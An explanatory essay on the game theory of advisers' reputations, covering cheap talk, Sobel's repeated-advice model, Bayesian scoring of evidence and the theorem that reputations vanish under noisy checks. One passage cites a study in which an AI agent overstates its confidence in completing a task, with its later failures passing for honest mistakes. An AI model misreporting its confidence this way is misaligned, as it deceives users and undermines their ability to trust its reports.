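# Why advisers' reputations fade, and what a receiver can learn when advice is rarely or never checked

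## Learning an adviser's type from past advice

In game theory, a party's reputation is what others believe about its character, based on its past behavior. Economists began to model reputation formally in the early 1980s, first for firms facing rivals and soon afterwards for people who give advice. A broker who recommends a fund, for example, knows more about it than the client does and may earn a commission on the sale. The client cannot tell from the recommendation alone whether it is sincere or motivated by the commission, but can keep a record of the broker's recommendations and compare them with what happened later.

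Such a record has limits, because a strategic party cannot forever keep a reputation for behaviour against its interest when the evidence is noisy, as Martin Cripps, George Mailath and Larry Samuelson proved in 2004. A small model is enough to apply their theorem to advice. An *adviser* observes something about a *state*, a fact such as whether an investment will make money, and sends a message about it. A *receiver* hears the message and decides what to do. Later the receiver may get some evidence about the state to compare with the message, which is called *verification*. The two then repeat the process with a new state.

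### Talk that costs nothing

The message in this model is *cheap talk*: the adviser can send any message, including a lie, without direct penalty, and the message proves nothing. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with models in which information is verifiable and a party can withhold it but cannot lie about it.

Talk of this kind can still carry information. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, imagine a firm, Rayco, that wants to put Sally in a demanding job if her ability is high and an undemanding job if it is low. Only Sally knows her ability. If the wrong job would make her miserable, through boredom or stress, she has no reason to lie, so she tells Rayco her ability and Rayco believes her. But if the demanding job pays better and Sally wants it whatever her ability, she would claim high ability even if hers were low, so Rayco learns nothing from the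 claim.

In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Sobel and Crawford (1982) studied the case where the two sides' interests differ somewhat. They found that in equilibrium, when neither side gains by changing only its own behaviour, the adviser reports only which of several ranges the truth lies in. This vagueness keeps the report believable. Farrell and Rabin explain that if Rayco only ever believes one of a few things about Sally, the next claim up may be too large an exaggeration to tempt her, because it would put her in a job she cannot handle.

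There is also always an equilibrium in which nobody listens, which game theorists call *babbling*. If Rayco ignores whatever Sally says, she has no reason to make her messages informative, and if they are uninformative, Rayco is right to ignore them. Farrell and Rabin think babbling is an absurd prediction when interests agree, because people who share a language start from what the words usually mean. But when interests flatly conflict, a single round of cheap talk has no better equilibrium. The receiver can hope to learn more when advice is repeated, because old messages stay on the record and the truth about them may come out.

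### Two types, and a reputation that is a number

Mailath and Samuelson (2013), in *Reputations in Repeated Games*, distinguish two meanings economists give the word reputation. Sometimes it only describes an equilibrium in which two players cooperate because each expects a lapse to bring punishment. An observer might say the players are maintaining their reputations, but neither learns anything about the other. In the second meaning, the receiver does not know the adviser's *type*, and the adviser's reputation is the receiver's current belief about that type. The receiver can learn from a record of past advice only in this second sense of reputation.

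Almost everything that follows needs only two types of adviser. The *honest type* always reports what they observed. The *strategic type* reports whatever serves their own long-run payoff, which may often be the truth. In the general theory, these are the "commitment type" and the "normal type", and Mailath and Samuelson describe the commitment type as having no payoffs and simply following a rule. *A Reputation for Honesty* (2020) uses the same contrast, between a player who never lies and an opportunist who incurs no direct penalty for lying.

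Being honest in this sense requires more than being well-meaning. Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, studied an adviser who wants exactly what the receiver wants but might be mistaken for a biased adviser who always pushes for the same decision. Recommending that decision then lowers the adviser's reputation even when the recommendation proves correct. An adviser who wants to be heard in later rounds may therefore distort today's report, and if this concern is strong enough, no information reaches the receiver. The honest type does not weigh its reputation in this way. This simplification helps the receiver, who can at least be sure how one of the two types behaves.

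Write $\pi$ for the reputation, the probability the receiver gives to the adviser being honest. The odds of honesty are $\pi/(1-\pi)$, so that a reputation of 50% is odds of 1 and a reputation of 80% is odds of 4. When some evidence $E$ comes in, Bayes' rule has the receiver multiply the odds by a likelihood ratio, the probability of that evidence from an honest adviser divided by its probability from a strategic one. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a sum:

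$$\log\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}}{1-\pi_{\text{new}}} = \log\frac{\pi}{1-\pi} + \log\frac{P(E\mid\text{honest})}{P(E\mid\text{strategic})}$$

Each checked report adds one number to a running total. The number is positive if an honest adviser would be more likely than a strategic one to produce the evidence, negative if less likely, and zero if equally likely. Arbital's *Bayes' rule*, an online tutorial, uses powers of two to work out the odds that the person coming to pick you up is Betty. The total starts at 0, which means even odds, and three pieces of evidence add −1, +2 and +1. The final total of +2 means odds of 4 to 1, or an 80% probability, that the person is Betty.

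Good (1979), who was Alan Turing's statistical assistant, recalls in *A. M. Turing's statistical work in World War II* how Turing scored evidence this way in wartime codebreaking. Turing measured it in "decibans", ten times the base-10 logarithm of the likelihood ratio. Turing also remarked that the expected weight of evidence in favour of a true hypothesis is never negative. A run of bad luck can mislead a receiver who adds up the terms, but on average the evidence does not count against the adviser's true type.

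### A friend or an enemy, checked every round

*A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) introduced the standard model of repeated advice. The receiver depends on an adviser who may be a friend, who shares the receiver's interests, or an enemy, who gains from the receiver's mistakes. Either type can claim to be a friend, so an adviser can build credibility only by repeatedly giving accurate and valuable information. The receiver finds out after every round whether the report was true. An enemy therefore has reason to tell the truth for a time, then use the credibility this builds to deceive the receiver when a lie is worth the most.

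Ettinger and Jehiel (2020), in *An experiment on deception, reputation and trust*, illustrate the enemy's strategy with the Red Orchestra, a Soviet spy network in the Second World War. German forces took control of the network and kept its radios transmitting. At first they sent Moscow accurate and important information, probably to preserve its trust until a false report would do real damage.

A small version of Sobel's game lasts twenty rounds. In each round the state is 0 or 1 with equal odds, and the adviser knows it exactly. The receiver picks a number between 0 and 1, earns more the closer it is to the state, and then learns the state. The fifth round counts five times as much as any other. One adviser in five is a friend who always tells the truth, and the rest are enemies whose payoff grows with the receiver's error.

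Suppose an enemy who has not yet lied lies in the current round with probability $p$. A friend always reports truthfully and such an enemy does so with probability $1-p$, so a true report multiplies the odds that the adviser is a friend by $1/(1-p)$. Ettinger and Jehiel calculate that in the game's only equilibrium, $p$ is about 0.48, 0.46, 0.39 and 0.20 in the first four rounds and 1 in the fifth. By Bayes' rule, these figures imply that a clean record raises the adviser's reputation from 20% to 33%, then 47%, 59% and 65%. A true report in the fifth round raises it to 100%, because an enemy who had not yet lied would always lie in that round.

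Up to the big round, early true reports earn more trust than later ones because an enemy is quite likely to lie early on, which makes a true report informative. Enemies spread their first lies over several rounds because any single plan would fail if receivers expected it. If all enemies waited until the fifth round to lie, receivers would fully believe the first four reports, which would make the enemies lose money, and would then distrust the fifth.

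A friend never sends a false report, so a single one proves that the adviser is an enemy. The likelihood ratio falls to zero and its logarithm to minus infinity, so no number of later true reports can restore the adviser's reputation. From then on both sides babble, meaning that the enemy lies half the time and the receiver picks ½ whatever the message.

One lie ends the reputation because the adviser knew the state, so an honest adviser could not have been wrong, and the receiver saw the state, so the receiver could not have misjudged the report. If either condition fails, a report that seems false may have an innocent explanation. Benabou and Laroque (1992), in *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets*, drop the first condition. Their insiders and market gurus have private information that is sometimes wrong, so an opportunist among them can manipulate prices repeatedly without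 ever being fully found out. Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026), in *The Confidence Game*, find the same effect for an AI agent that reports how confident it is of completing a task. When the user expects honest reports, a failure after an overconfident report looks like an honest mistake.

This is a case of *imperfect monitoring*, in which the receiver sees only a noisy signal of what the adviser did, so an error does not prove that the adviser lied.

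### A running example

Suppose an investment adviser gets a private signal each month about whether that month's investment will pay. The state is 1 if it will and 0 if it will not, with equal odds, and the signal is right 90% of the time. The honest type reports the signal. The strategic type reverses it in 20% of rounds, chosen at random, and reports it truthfully in the others. This set-up is close to Morris's, except that the strategic type lies at a fixed rate.

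The honest type's reports match the state 90% of the time. The strategic type's reports match it 74% of the time, because the signal is right and the adviser passes it on with probability 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and the signal is wrong and the adviser reverses it with probability 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. Both types send each message half the time, so a report alone doesn't change the adviser's reputation, and the receiver learns about the type only by comparing the report with the state.

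Starting from even odds, one check has these effects:

| What the receiver sees | Probability, honest type | Probability, strategic type | Likelihood ratio | Natural log | New reputation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report matches the state | 0.90 | 0.74 | 1.22 | +0.20 | 55% |
| Report does not match | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.38 | −0.96 | 28% |

A mismatch lowers the adviser's reputation, but about five matches make up for it. A mismatch counts for more than a match because both types are usually correct, while the strategic type is wrong more than twice as often as the other. Over a longer record, the reputation rises if fewer than about 17% of the reports were wrong. Nine matches and one mismatch, in any order, raise it from 50% to 69%, while seven matches and three mismatches lower it from 50% to 18%.

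A correct tip changes the weight of evidence by 0.85 of a deciban, Turing's unit, and a wrong one changes it by −4.1 decibans. I. J. Good thought that the smallest change human intuition can perceive directly was about a deciban, or perhaps half of one. If he was right, a client going by feel would hardly register one correct tip but would certainly notice a wrong one.

These calculations assume the receiver knows that the adviser's signal is 90% accurate and that a strategic adviser reverses 20% of its signals. Without knowing the signal's accuracy, the receiver couldn't tell whether a record of 74% correct came from this strategic adviser or from an honest one with a poorer signal, since it fits both equally well. In Arghal and colleagues' model, the user is unsure of both the agent's ability and its honesty, and a single outcome can move the two beliefs in opposite directions. The receiver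 also needs the reversal rate because the likelihood ratio depends on what the receiver thinks a strategic adviser does. If the strategic type reversed only 5% of signals, its reports would match the state 86% of the time, and a mismatch would lower the adviser's reputation from 50% to 42% instead of 28%. If it reversed none, the two types would be indistinguishable, but this would do no harm while it lasted. A real strategic adviser would choose the rate and would probably change it as its reputation rose or fell, as the enemy does in Sobel's model. Holding it at 20% keeps the arithmetic simple.

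A bad reputation also matters less here than in Sobel's game, where the receiver had no use for an exposed enemy's messages. A client who was certain of facing the strategic type would still get advice that is right 74% of the time, much better than a coin toss. If the client thinks the two types are equally likely, the next report is right with probability 82%, which rises to 83% after a match and falls to 78% after a mismatch. The client's opinion of the adviser can therefore change a lot while the sensible response to the next report barely changes.

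So far the receiver has seen the state exactly at the end of every round. This is the most favourable of four situations, but monitoring is still imperfect because the adviser's own signal is wrong one time in ten. In the second situation, the receiver sees the state with noise, as when an auditor who sometimes errs grades the advice. *Persuasion for the Long-Run* (Best and Quigley, 2016) models a case of this kind, in which each round ends with a noisy signal of what the adviser privately knew. In the third, the receiver sees the state late. Someone who follows a pension adviser's monthly recommendations, for example, can make hundreds of contributions before learning whether the earliest ones were wise. In the fourth, the receiver never sees the state, as when a patient has an operation and cannot find out whether they would have recovered without it.

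## The theorem that reputations disappear

The running example fixed how often a strategic adviser lies. An adviser free to choose might never lie, and the client would then never find out which type they had hired. But *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, 2004) proved that if checks are noisy and the adviser gains when a lie is believed, a receiver facing a strategic adviser eventually becomes almost certain that the adviser is strategic. This happens in every equilibrium and at any fixed level of patience, even if the adviser knows exactly how valuable the reputation is.

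### A game with two choices on each side

The example that Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2003) use in a working paper of the same title has no advice in it. Mailath (2007), in *Reputation Effects*, presents it as a firm choosing how much effort to make, with customers who see only whether the meal was good. It also works for advice. In each round the adviser either reports the signal truthfully or reverses it, and the receiver, who cannot see which, either follows the report or takes a safer option. The adviser's payoff comes first in each cell:

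| | Receiver follows | Receiver plays safe |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser reports truthfully | 2, 3 | 0, 2 |
| Adviser reverses the signal | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

The adviser earns 1 more by reversing, whatever the receiver does, and 2 more if the receiver follows, whether or not the report is truthful. The receiver should follow if the report is more than 50% likely to be truthful and play safe if it is less. In a single round the adviser therefore reverses, the receiver plays safe and each gets 1, although both would do better if the adviser told the truth and the receiver followed.

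After each round, everyone sees whether the report matched the state. As in the running example, the signal is right 90% of the time, so a truthful report matches with probability $p=0.9$ and a reversed one with probability $q=0.1$. The receiver's payoff depends only on their own choice and whether the report matched, so they learn nothing more about the adviser from it. If they follow the report, their payoff is 3.375 after a match and −0.375 after a mismatch. If they play safe, it is 2.125 after a match and 0.875 after a mismatch, a gap one third as large.

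The game has infinitely many rounds. The adviser discounts future payoffs by a factor $\delta$ per round, where $\delta$ is below 1 and is closer to 1 for a more patient adviser. Overall payoffs are weighted averages of the payoffs in each round, so an adviser who gets 2 every round has an overall payoff of 2.

### What a known strategic adviser can earn

An adviser who could make a binding public promise to report truthfully would get 2 per round. Without such a promise, an adviser whom everyone knows to be strategic cannot get quite that much, even with unlimited patience.

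Telling the truth costs this adviser 1 in the current round. It is worth doing only if receivers treat the adviser better after a match than after a mismatch. Truth raises the chance of a match by $p-q=0.8$, so the difference in later treatment has to be worth at least $1/0.8=1.25$. But one truthful report in ten fails to match anyway. Even an adviser who never lied would suffer the penalty in a tenth of rounds, at an average cost of 0.125. This gives the ceiling that Cripps and colleagues state:

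$$2-\frac{1-p}{p-q}=2-\frac{0.1}{0.8}=1.875$$

They also describe a simple equilibrium that reaches it. Each round, the adviser tosses a coin to decide whether to report the truth or its reverse, which leaves the receiver indifferent between following the advice and playing safe. The receiver always follows after a match but follows less often after a mismatch, about three times in eight if the adviser is very patient. The adviser averages about 1.875 per round and the receiver 1.5, even though the reports are no better than guesses about the state.

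### What a little doubt adds

Suppose now that receivers think there is a 1% chance that the adviser is the honest type. Fudenberg and Levine (1992), in *Maintaining a Reputation when Strategies are Imperfectly Observed*, found bounds on what a long-lived player can earn in any equilibrium of such a game. Because of the 1% chance, their lower bound approaches 2 as the adviser becomes more patient, so a strategic adviser who is patient enough earns more than 1.875 in every equilibrium.

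The reason is that a strategic adviser can always copy the honest type. Suppose first that checks are exact, so receivers see whether each report was truthful. In the lecture slides *Reputation Effects in Repeated Games*, Wolitzky (2024) counts how often receivers can then fail to trust an adviser who always tells the truth. A receiver withholds trust only if truth seems no more than 50% likely, and a truthful report then at least doubles the adviser's reputation. A reputation that starts at 1% can double at most six times without passing 100%, so receivers can fail to trust this adviser at most six times.

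With noisy checks, a similar limit holds on average. A method due to Olivier Gossner, which Wolitzky mentions, bounds the total of the receivers' expected prediction errors. A receiver who plays safe gives a match a probability of at most 50%, while an adviser who copies the honest type produces one with probability 90%. The receiver's prediction error, measured by the relative entropy between these two forecasts, is therefore at least 0.37. If receivers initially give the honest type a probability of 1%, the expected errors total at most $\ln 100$, about 4.6, so receivers play safe in at most 12.5 rounds on average. The adviser loses 2 in each such round, so the adviser's payoff is at least $2-25(1-\delta)$. This exceeds the ceiling of 1.875 once $\delta$ is above 0.995.

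The bound is 2 because the honest type here always tells the truth. If receivers also thought the adviser might be a type that tells the truth in just over half of rounds, a patient adviser could copy that type, keep the receivers' trust and average almost 2.5.

*The fragility of reputation effects* (Vong, 2026) uses the same game to show that the bound depends on receivers knowing how accurate an honest adviser would be. Suppose receivers believe that an honest adviser's reports would match the state 91% of the time, when the best anyone can do is 90%. A long record of 90% then counts slightly against honesty. Vong proves that with any fixed error of this kind, however small, a sufficiently patient adviser can earn no more than about 1.875 in any equilibrium. But the effect builds slowly. If the receivers' alternative explanation is a strategic adviser who has been telling the truth all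 along, an error of one percentage point takes about 3,900 checks to cut the odds of honesty tenfold. That is more than three centuries of monthly advice, so Vong's result undermines the theory's limiting case more than it undermines the reputations of actual advisers.

### The theorem and its assumptions

Cripps and colleagues make three assumptions. The first is *full support*, which means that every outcome the receiver might see has some chance of occurring, whatever the adviser does. Here a truthful report can fail to match and a reversed report can match, so a mismatch never proves a reversal.

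The next condition is *identification*, meaning that different behaviour produces different long-run frequencies in what the receiver sees. Each of the adviser's actions has a column of two numbers, the probabilities of a match and a mismatch under that action. These columns must be linearly independent, so that no column is a weighted sum of the others. Here the columns are (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), which are independent, so a receiver who saw matches in 74% of a very long run of rounds could work out that the adviser had told the truth in 80% of them.

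The remaining assumption, *non-credible commitment*, is that the receiver has a single best reply to the honest type, and that honesty is not the strategic type's best response to that reply in a single round. Following is the receiver's best reply to an honest adviser because it gives the receiver 3, while playing safe gives 2. Once the receiver follows, the adviser gets 3 from reversing and 2 from telling the truth.

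By Theorem 1, a strategic adviser's reputation converges to zero with probability one in any equilibrium. The same economists note in a later paper that an honest adviser's reputation converges to 100%. The receiver learns the adviser's type in either case, which hurts only the strategic adviser.

Both parts of the incentive assumption matter. If honesty were the strategic type's best response, both types could tell the truth forever, and the receiver would never learn which was which but would have no reason to care. To see why the receiver must also have a single best reply, suppose the committed type tossed a coin between truth and reversal instead of being honest. Following and playing safe would then be equally good replies, so a strategic adviser could play the coin-tossing equilibrium described above, behave exactly like the committed type and keep that reputation permanently.

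### Two limits taken in different orders

The theorem seems at first to contradict Fudenberg and Levine's bound. The bound guarantees a patient adviser a payoff of nearly 2 because receivers think the adviser might be honest, but the theorem implies that receivers will eventually stop thinking so.

The two results hold different things fixed. Fudenberg and Levine fix the starting reputation and then ask how patient the adviser has to be. Cripps and colleagues fix the adviser's patience and let the rounds go by. In the advice game, the guarantee at a reputation of $\pi$ is roughly

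$$2-\frac{2(1-\delta)\ln(1/\pi)}{0.37}$$

The guarantee shrinks as the reputation falls. An adviser with $\delta=0.999$ is guaranteed more than 1.875 until the reputation falls to about one in ten billion. Below that level, the guarantee is no better than the most a known strategic adviser can get. By the theorem, a strategic adviser's reputation eventually falls below any such level, however low.

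Discounting also explains how an adviser can have a high overall payoff but do poorly in the long run. As Wolitzky points out, the payoff depends mainly on roughly the first $1/(1-\delta)$ rounds. If $\delta$ is 0.99, the first hundred rounds carry 63% of the total weight. An adviser can therefore earn nearly all of their discounted payoff before losing their reputation.

### The proof

The proof assumes that a strategic adviser's reputation might survive and derives a contradiction. A receiver who updates by Bayes' rule can't expect their opinion to move in a particular direction, because they would already have moved it. In the running example, a client who starts at 50% will go to 55% after a match, which they think 82% likely, or to 28% after a mismatch, which they think 18% likely. The average, weighted by these probabilities, is 50%. A sequence with this property is a *martingale*.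 A martingale that stays between fixed limits converges with probability one, so the reputation, which stays between 0 and 1, must settle at some value.

If it settles down, the updates must shrink to nothing. Write $\pi_t$ for the reputation in round $t$ and $x_t$ for the probability that the receiver gives to a strategic adviser telling the truth in that round. An honest adviser produces a match with probability 0.9 and a strategic one with probability $0.1+0.8x_t$, so the gap between them is $0.8(1-x_t)$. From Bayes' rule, Cripps and colleagues show that the larger of the two possible updates is at least $\pi_t(1-\pi_t)$ times this gap. It follows that

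$$\pi_t(1-\pi_t)\times 0.8\,(1-x_t)\to 0$$

Either the reputation goes to 0 or 1, or the receiver comes to expect the same behaviour from both types. Identification lets us infer similar behaviour from similar match rates. If truth and reversal produced matches equally often, the 0.8 in the formula would be 0, and the formula would not restrict $x_t$.

A strategic adviser's reputation has zero probability of going to 1. When the adviser is strategic, the expected odds of honesty in every later round equal the starting odds, so the odds can't grow without limit with any positive probability. If they start even, for example, the chance that they ever reach 1,000 to 1 for a strategic adviser is at most one in a thousand.

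Suppose, then, that a strategic adviser has some chance of keeping its reputation above, say, 30% forever. Whenever this happens, $x_t$ must approach 1, so the receiver comes to expect the truth from both types. Following the advice is the only best reply to honesty, so it is also the best reply to anything close enough to honesty. After some date, the receiver is therefore nearly sure to follow the advice in every later round. The adviser has seen all the receiver's evidence and can work this out.

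At this point the strategic adviser has no good reason to keep telling the truth. Suppose an adviser who reports truthfully thinks there is only a one in a thousand chance that the receiver will ever stop following. A truthful report fails to match one time in ten, so even after a mismatch the chance that the receiver will ever stop is at most one in a hundred. Otherwise the overall chance would be higher than one in a thousand. Reversing the signal makes a mismatch more likely, but it can't lead to anything worse than a mismatch. As the adviser grows more confident that the receiver will keep following, the expected loss from reversing falls towards zero, while the gain in the current round stays at 1. For any fixed $\delta$ the gain eventually exceeds the loss, and the strategic adviser reverses.

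The strategic adviser's incentive to lie contradicts the assumption that the receiver expects this adviser to tell the truth, because in equilibrium the receiver's expectations take the adviser's incentives into account. The step about mismatches relies on full support, because honest behaviour must sometimes produce the same bad outcomes as a lie. It also relies on discounting, since an adviser who cared equally about all future rounds might give up a gain today for tiny effects in the distant future.

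In Wolitzky's account, a strategic adviser may lie only rarely once trust is secure, but the lies keep recurring, and together they wear the reputation down.

### Why exact checks escape

When checks are exact, a reputation for honesty can last forever. Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2002) describe such an equilibrium in the first version of their paper. The strategic adviser tells the truth in every round and the receiver follows the advice. If the adviser reverses a signal, he reverses it in every later round too, and the receiver always plays safe from then on. Lying therefore earns the adviser 3 once and 1 per round afterwards, while telling the truth earns 2 per round, so he stays truthful as long as $\delta$ is at least one half. Both types of adviser behave identically, so the reputation stays where it began.

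The proof breaks down here because a truthful adviser never makes a false report. The receiver can always follow an adviser whose reports have all been true and still be ready to stop at the first lie. With noisy checks, a receiver who punished every mismatch this harshly would soon punish an honest adviser too.

Checks on advice are exact only if the adviser always knows the state and the receiver always learns it, as in Sobel's game. Even there, the enemy eventually lies because the game has a last round. Almost all human advisers are sometimes wrong, so the theorem's noisy case is the usual one.

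Even exact checks do not always keep a reputation from disappearing. Cripps and colleagues point out that if the committed type tells the truth only three times in four, a lie no longer proves that the adviser is strategic, and the theorem applies again. This is the situation of a receiver who thinks well-meaning advisers sometimes misreport out of carelessness.

### Where play ends up

Theorem 2 shows that once the reputation has gone, play approaches an equilibrium of the game in which the adviser's type is public from the start. In the advice game, a patient adviser's payoff for the remaining rounds starts close to 2 but ends up between 1 and 1.875.

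For this reason, Cripps and colleagues suggest that receivers who each play once may care how early they play. An adviser's early clients deal with someone who has a reputation to use, while later clients deal with someone whose type is nearly public. A new client often doesn't know how long the adviser has been working, which is one reason Cripps and colleagues give for studying the long run.

Theorem 3 shows that for any starting reputation there is an equilibrium in which, with probability as close to one as desired, a strategic adviser eventually reverses every signal and the receiver always plays safe. If the adviser is patient, this equilibrium begins with a long period of near-complete truth and trust. Once the reputation is very low, both sides play the one-round equilibrium for a fixed number of rounds, whatever happens. If a lucky run of matches has revived the reputation by the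 end of that block, play moves permanently to a different equilibrium. Otherwise, another block begins. A revival is therefore possible, but it is less likely the lower the reputation is when the first block begins. The theorem also requires that a small reputation can have only a small effect on the adviser's equilibrium payoff. Cripps and colleagues suspect that this condition is unnecessary but could not prove it.

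The main theorem still holds when the receiver considers a long, or even infinite, list of fixed types. One type might always tell the truth, for example, and another might do so 80% of the time. Two different fixed types cannot both stay plausible forever, because their match rates differ. If the adviser is strategic, the probability the receiver assigns to each type that satisfies the non-credible commitment assumption goes to zero. A type that always reverses can survive, since reversing and playing safe form an equilibrium of the single round, but an adviser gains nothing by being taken for that type. Cripps and colleagues extend the result to committed types whose behaviour changes with the public record, provided this behaviour remains incompatible with equilibrium in the long run.

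### Returning clients and private opinions

The original theorem mainly covers a series of receivers who each play once and whose opinions the adviser can work out. But advice often goes to one returning client whose opinion is private. The working paper *Disappearing Private Reputations in Long-Run Relationships* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, 2004; published as an article in 2007) extends the theorem to this case.

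A returning client may not choose what is best for the current round. They may, for instance, follow a doubtful tip to see how it turns out. The proof is more difficult to extend to cases where the adviser can't see the receiver's opinion of them. The original argument relied on the adviser knowing when the receiver had become firmly trusting, since a lie then does little damage to the adviser's reputation. An adviser who doesn't know their own reputation may not recognise when this has happened.

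The extended proof shows that if something in the client's private history makes the client trust the adviser from then on, the adviser will eventually learn of that trust, because the client's behaviour will keep reflecting it. This requires the further assumption that the adviser's own observations identify what the client does. The assumption holds for a broker who earns commission on each trade, but the extension as stated does not cover the writer of an investment newsletter who never hears from readers.

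With these changes, a strategic adviser's reputation still goes to zero. Long-run play now approaches a *correlated equilibrium*, in which the players' choices can be linked through related private information, here their separate memories of the relationship. Reputations also disappear in sufficiently long relationships with a known end. The honest type can be a machine that follows a rule or an adviser with different preferences, as long as those preferences lead to the same kind of openly predictable behaviour.

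### How long it takes

Theorem 1 does not specify how quickly a reputation converges to zero. The reputation might take a dozen rounds to become negligible, or a million. The theorem even leaves open whether, for every date, some equilibrium keeps the reputation alive past that date.

The later paper closes that gap. For any small threshold, such as 1%, there is a date after which a strategic adviser's reputation stays below 1% with a probability of more than 99%, and the same date works for every equilibrium. Cripps and colleagues prove this by contradiction. If, for any date, there were equilibria in which reputations lasted beyond it, a sequence of them would have a limit, and that limit would be an equilibrium with a permanent reputation, which the theorem rules out. This proof shows that the date exists but still gives no way to calculate it. The date may also vary with the level of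 patience, the degree of noise and the starting reputation.

Patience, like noise, can slow learning, at least where records are incomplete. Pei (2020), in *Reputation Building under Observational Learning*, studied buyers who see all earlier buyers' choices but only a limited number of the seller's past actions. Clients are in a similar position when they know how popular an adviser is but have seen only a few of their recommendations. Pei constructed equilibria in which buyers always learn at some positive speed, but that speed falls towards zero as the seller becomes more patient. A patient seller will make an effort for even a slight chance of winning future buyers' trust, so in these equilibria trust responds very little to good conduct. However patient the seller is, they earn no more than in the worst equilibrium of a single round. This contrasts with Fudenberg and Levine's result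 for buyers with better records.

### Does advice satisfy the assumptions?

The game of truth or reversal satisfies all three assumptions, but it simplifies advice in two ways. First, the receiver can't act against a report. A real client who knew that an adviser reversed every signal would do the opposite and be right 90% of the time. The theorem still holds if the receiver has this option, because following is still the only best reply to honesty. But the long-run outcome changes, because an adviser known to be strategic would no longer want to reverse every time. Sobel's exposed enemy, who lies half the time so that the messages carry no information, is a more realistic end point.

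The other simplification is that a real adviser can ignore the signal altogether and always send the same message, like a broker who recommends buying every month. Adding this behaviour, for each of the two messages, gives four possible rules. If the receiver sees both the message and the state, the probabilities of what they see are:

| Message and state | Truthful | Reversed | Always "invest" | Always "don't" |
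|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Invest", and it pays | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0 |
| "Invest", and it does not pay | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0 |
| "Don't", and it would have paid | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.50 |
| "Don't", and it would not have paid | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.50 |

The zeros violate full support, so the theorem as stated no longer applies. Identification also fails when both constant messages are available, because the truthful and reversed columns add up to the same numbers as the two constant columns. An adviser who tosses a coin between truth and reversal therefore looks the same as one who picks a message at random.

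Neither failure seems to damage the argument. The proof uses identification only to distinguish honesty from everything else, and that is still possible here. Truthful reports match the state 90% of the time, constant messages 50% and reversed reports 10%, so any mixture that includes something other than truth falls below 90%. As for full support, Cripps and colleagues remark in their 2002 version that the key requirement is that the evidence not reveal the adviser's action. The truthful column has no zeros, so any outcome a dishonest adviser produces could also have come from an honest one. The conclusion therefore probably still holds, though this is not a proof. Both points depend on the receiver seeing the state, since truth and reversal would look identical from the messages alone.

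According to Cripps and colleagues, a strategic adviser in Benabou and Laroque's model of advice eventually reveals their type in every *Markov* equilibrium, meaning one in which behaviour depends only on the current reputation. The argument is simpler than the general proof. If a strategic adviser were certain to tell the truth in some round, the outcome would reveal nothing about their type, and their reputation would not change. Later play would then be the same whatever happened, so the adviser would gain nothing by telling the truth. A strategic adviser must therefore lie with some probability in every round, and every check gives the receiver a little more information.

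This is consistent with Benabou and Laroque's finding that an opportunist is never fully found out, because a reputation can converge to zero without ever reaching it. After any finite number of noisy checks, the adviser may still be honest but unlucky.

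## What keeps a reputation alive

The theorem rests on the general fact that anyone who keeps getting informative evidence about something fixed will eventually learn what it is. A strategic adviser's reputation can therefore last if the adviser's type may change, or if receivers see only part of the record. It can also last if the adviser no longer gains from lying, because a strategic adviser then behaves just as an honest one does.

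### Advisers who may have changed

Cripps and colleagues concluded from their theorem that a model of long-run reputations needs something that keeps renewing the receivers' uncertainty about types. Models usually do this through replacement, a small chance in each round that a new adviser takes over without the receivers noticing. For example, a newsletter may change its analyst, or a chat service may change its AI model. The same person can also change, perhaps because their firm starts paying commission.

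Suppose a replacement arrives with probability $r$ and is honest with probability $\pi_0$, the original starting reputation. If the reputation is $\pi$ after the latest check, it enters the next round as

$$\pi'=(1-r)\,\pi+r\,\pi_0$$

With $r=0.01$ and $\pi_0=0.5$, this is $0.99\pi+0.005$, so the reputation can never fall below 0.5% or rise above 99.5%. The limits are narrower in the running example because each check is weak evidence. An endless run of mismatches would lower the reputation to about 0.8%, and an endless run of matches would raise it to about 97%. Old evidence also matters less over time. If the checks stopped, the gap between the reputation and 50% would halve every 69 rounds, which is nearly six years of monthly advice.

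The floor matters because a patient adviser's guaranteed payoff depends on having some reputation left. In *Impermanent types and permanent reputations*, Ekmekci, Gossner and Wilson (2012) found lower bounds on that payoff that hold after any history. In the game of truth or reversal, suppose an adviser cares about future rounds only while still in the job, so that $\delta=1-r$. Even at the floor, this adviser is always guaranteed about 1.66 per round if $r$ is 1%, and about 1.95 if $r$ is 0.1%. The second figure is more than a known strategic adviser can ever get. Rarer replacement helps here only because it also makes the adviser more patient. If $r$ fell to zero while $\delta$ stayed fixed, the floor would fall to zero too, and the guarantee would disappear.

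An adviser can have a guaranteed payoff and still give the receiver dishonest advice. Cripps and colleagues mention an earlier model by Phelan, in which types change but checks are exact, so a single lie drops the reputation to its lowest level. With the numbers above, successive true reports then raise it from 0.5% to roughly 1.5%, 3%, 7%, 15%, 30% and 60%. During this climb, a strategic adviser lies just often enough that each report has an even chance of being true. Once the reputation passes 50%, a strategic adviser always lies, and the climb starts again. Receivers average 1.5 per round during the climb, no more than they got from the coin-tossing adviser of the previous section.

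Receivers do better when they fear that an adviser is incompetent. In *Who Wants a Good Reputation?* (2001), Mailath and Samuelson studied a market of competent firms, which choose how hard to work, and inept firms, which can only do poor work. Their model has no honest type to imitate. A competent firm is like an adviser who can research each investment or skip the research, and whose fee depends on what clients expect. If types never changed, hard work would eventually convince clients that this adviser was competent. One bad result would then barely change the fee, so the adviser would stop doing the research. Because clients can foresee this, the adviser never does any research in the simplest version of the model, if behaviour depends only on the current reputation and involves no randomising.

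Replacement prevents this by keeping clients from being quite sure. In the running example, a mismatch would lower a reputation of 99.9999% only to 99.9997%. With $r=0.01$, the highest attainable reputation is 97%, and a mismatch would lower it to 93%. If research is cheap enough, there is an equilibrium in which the competent adviser always does it. So an adviser can benefit when clients keep worrying that the adviser has gone bad, and the clients get better advice too.

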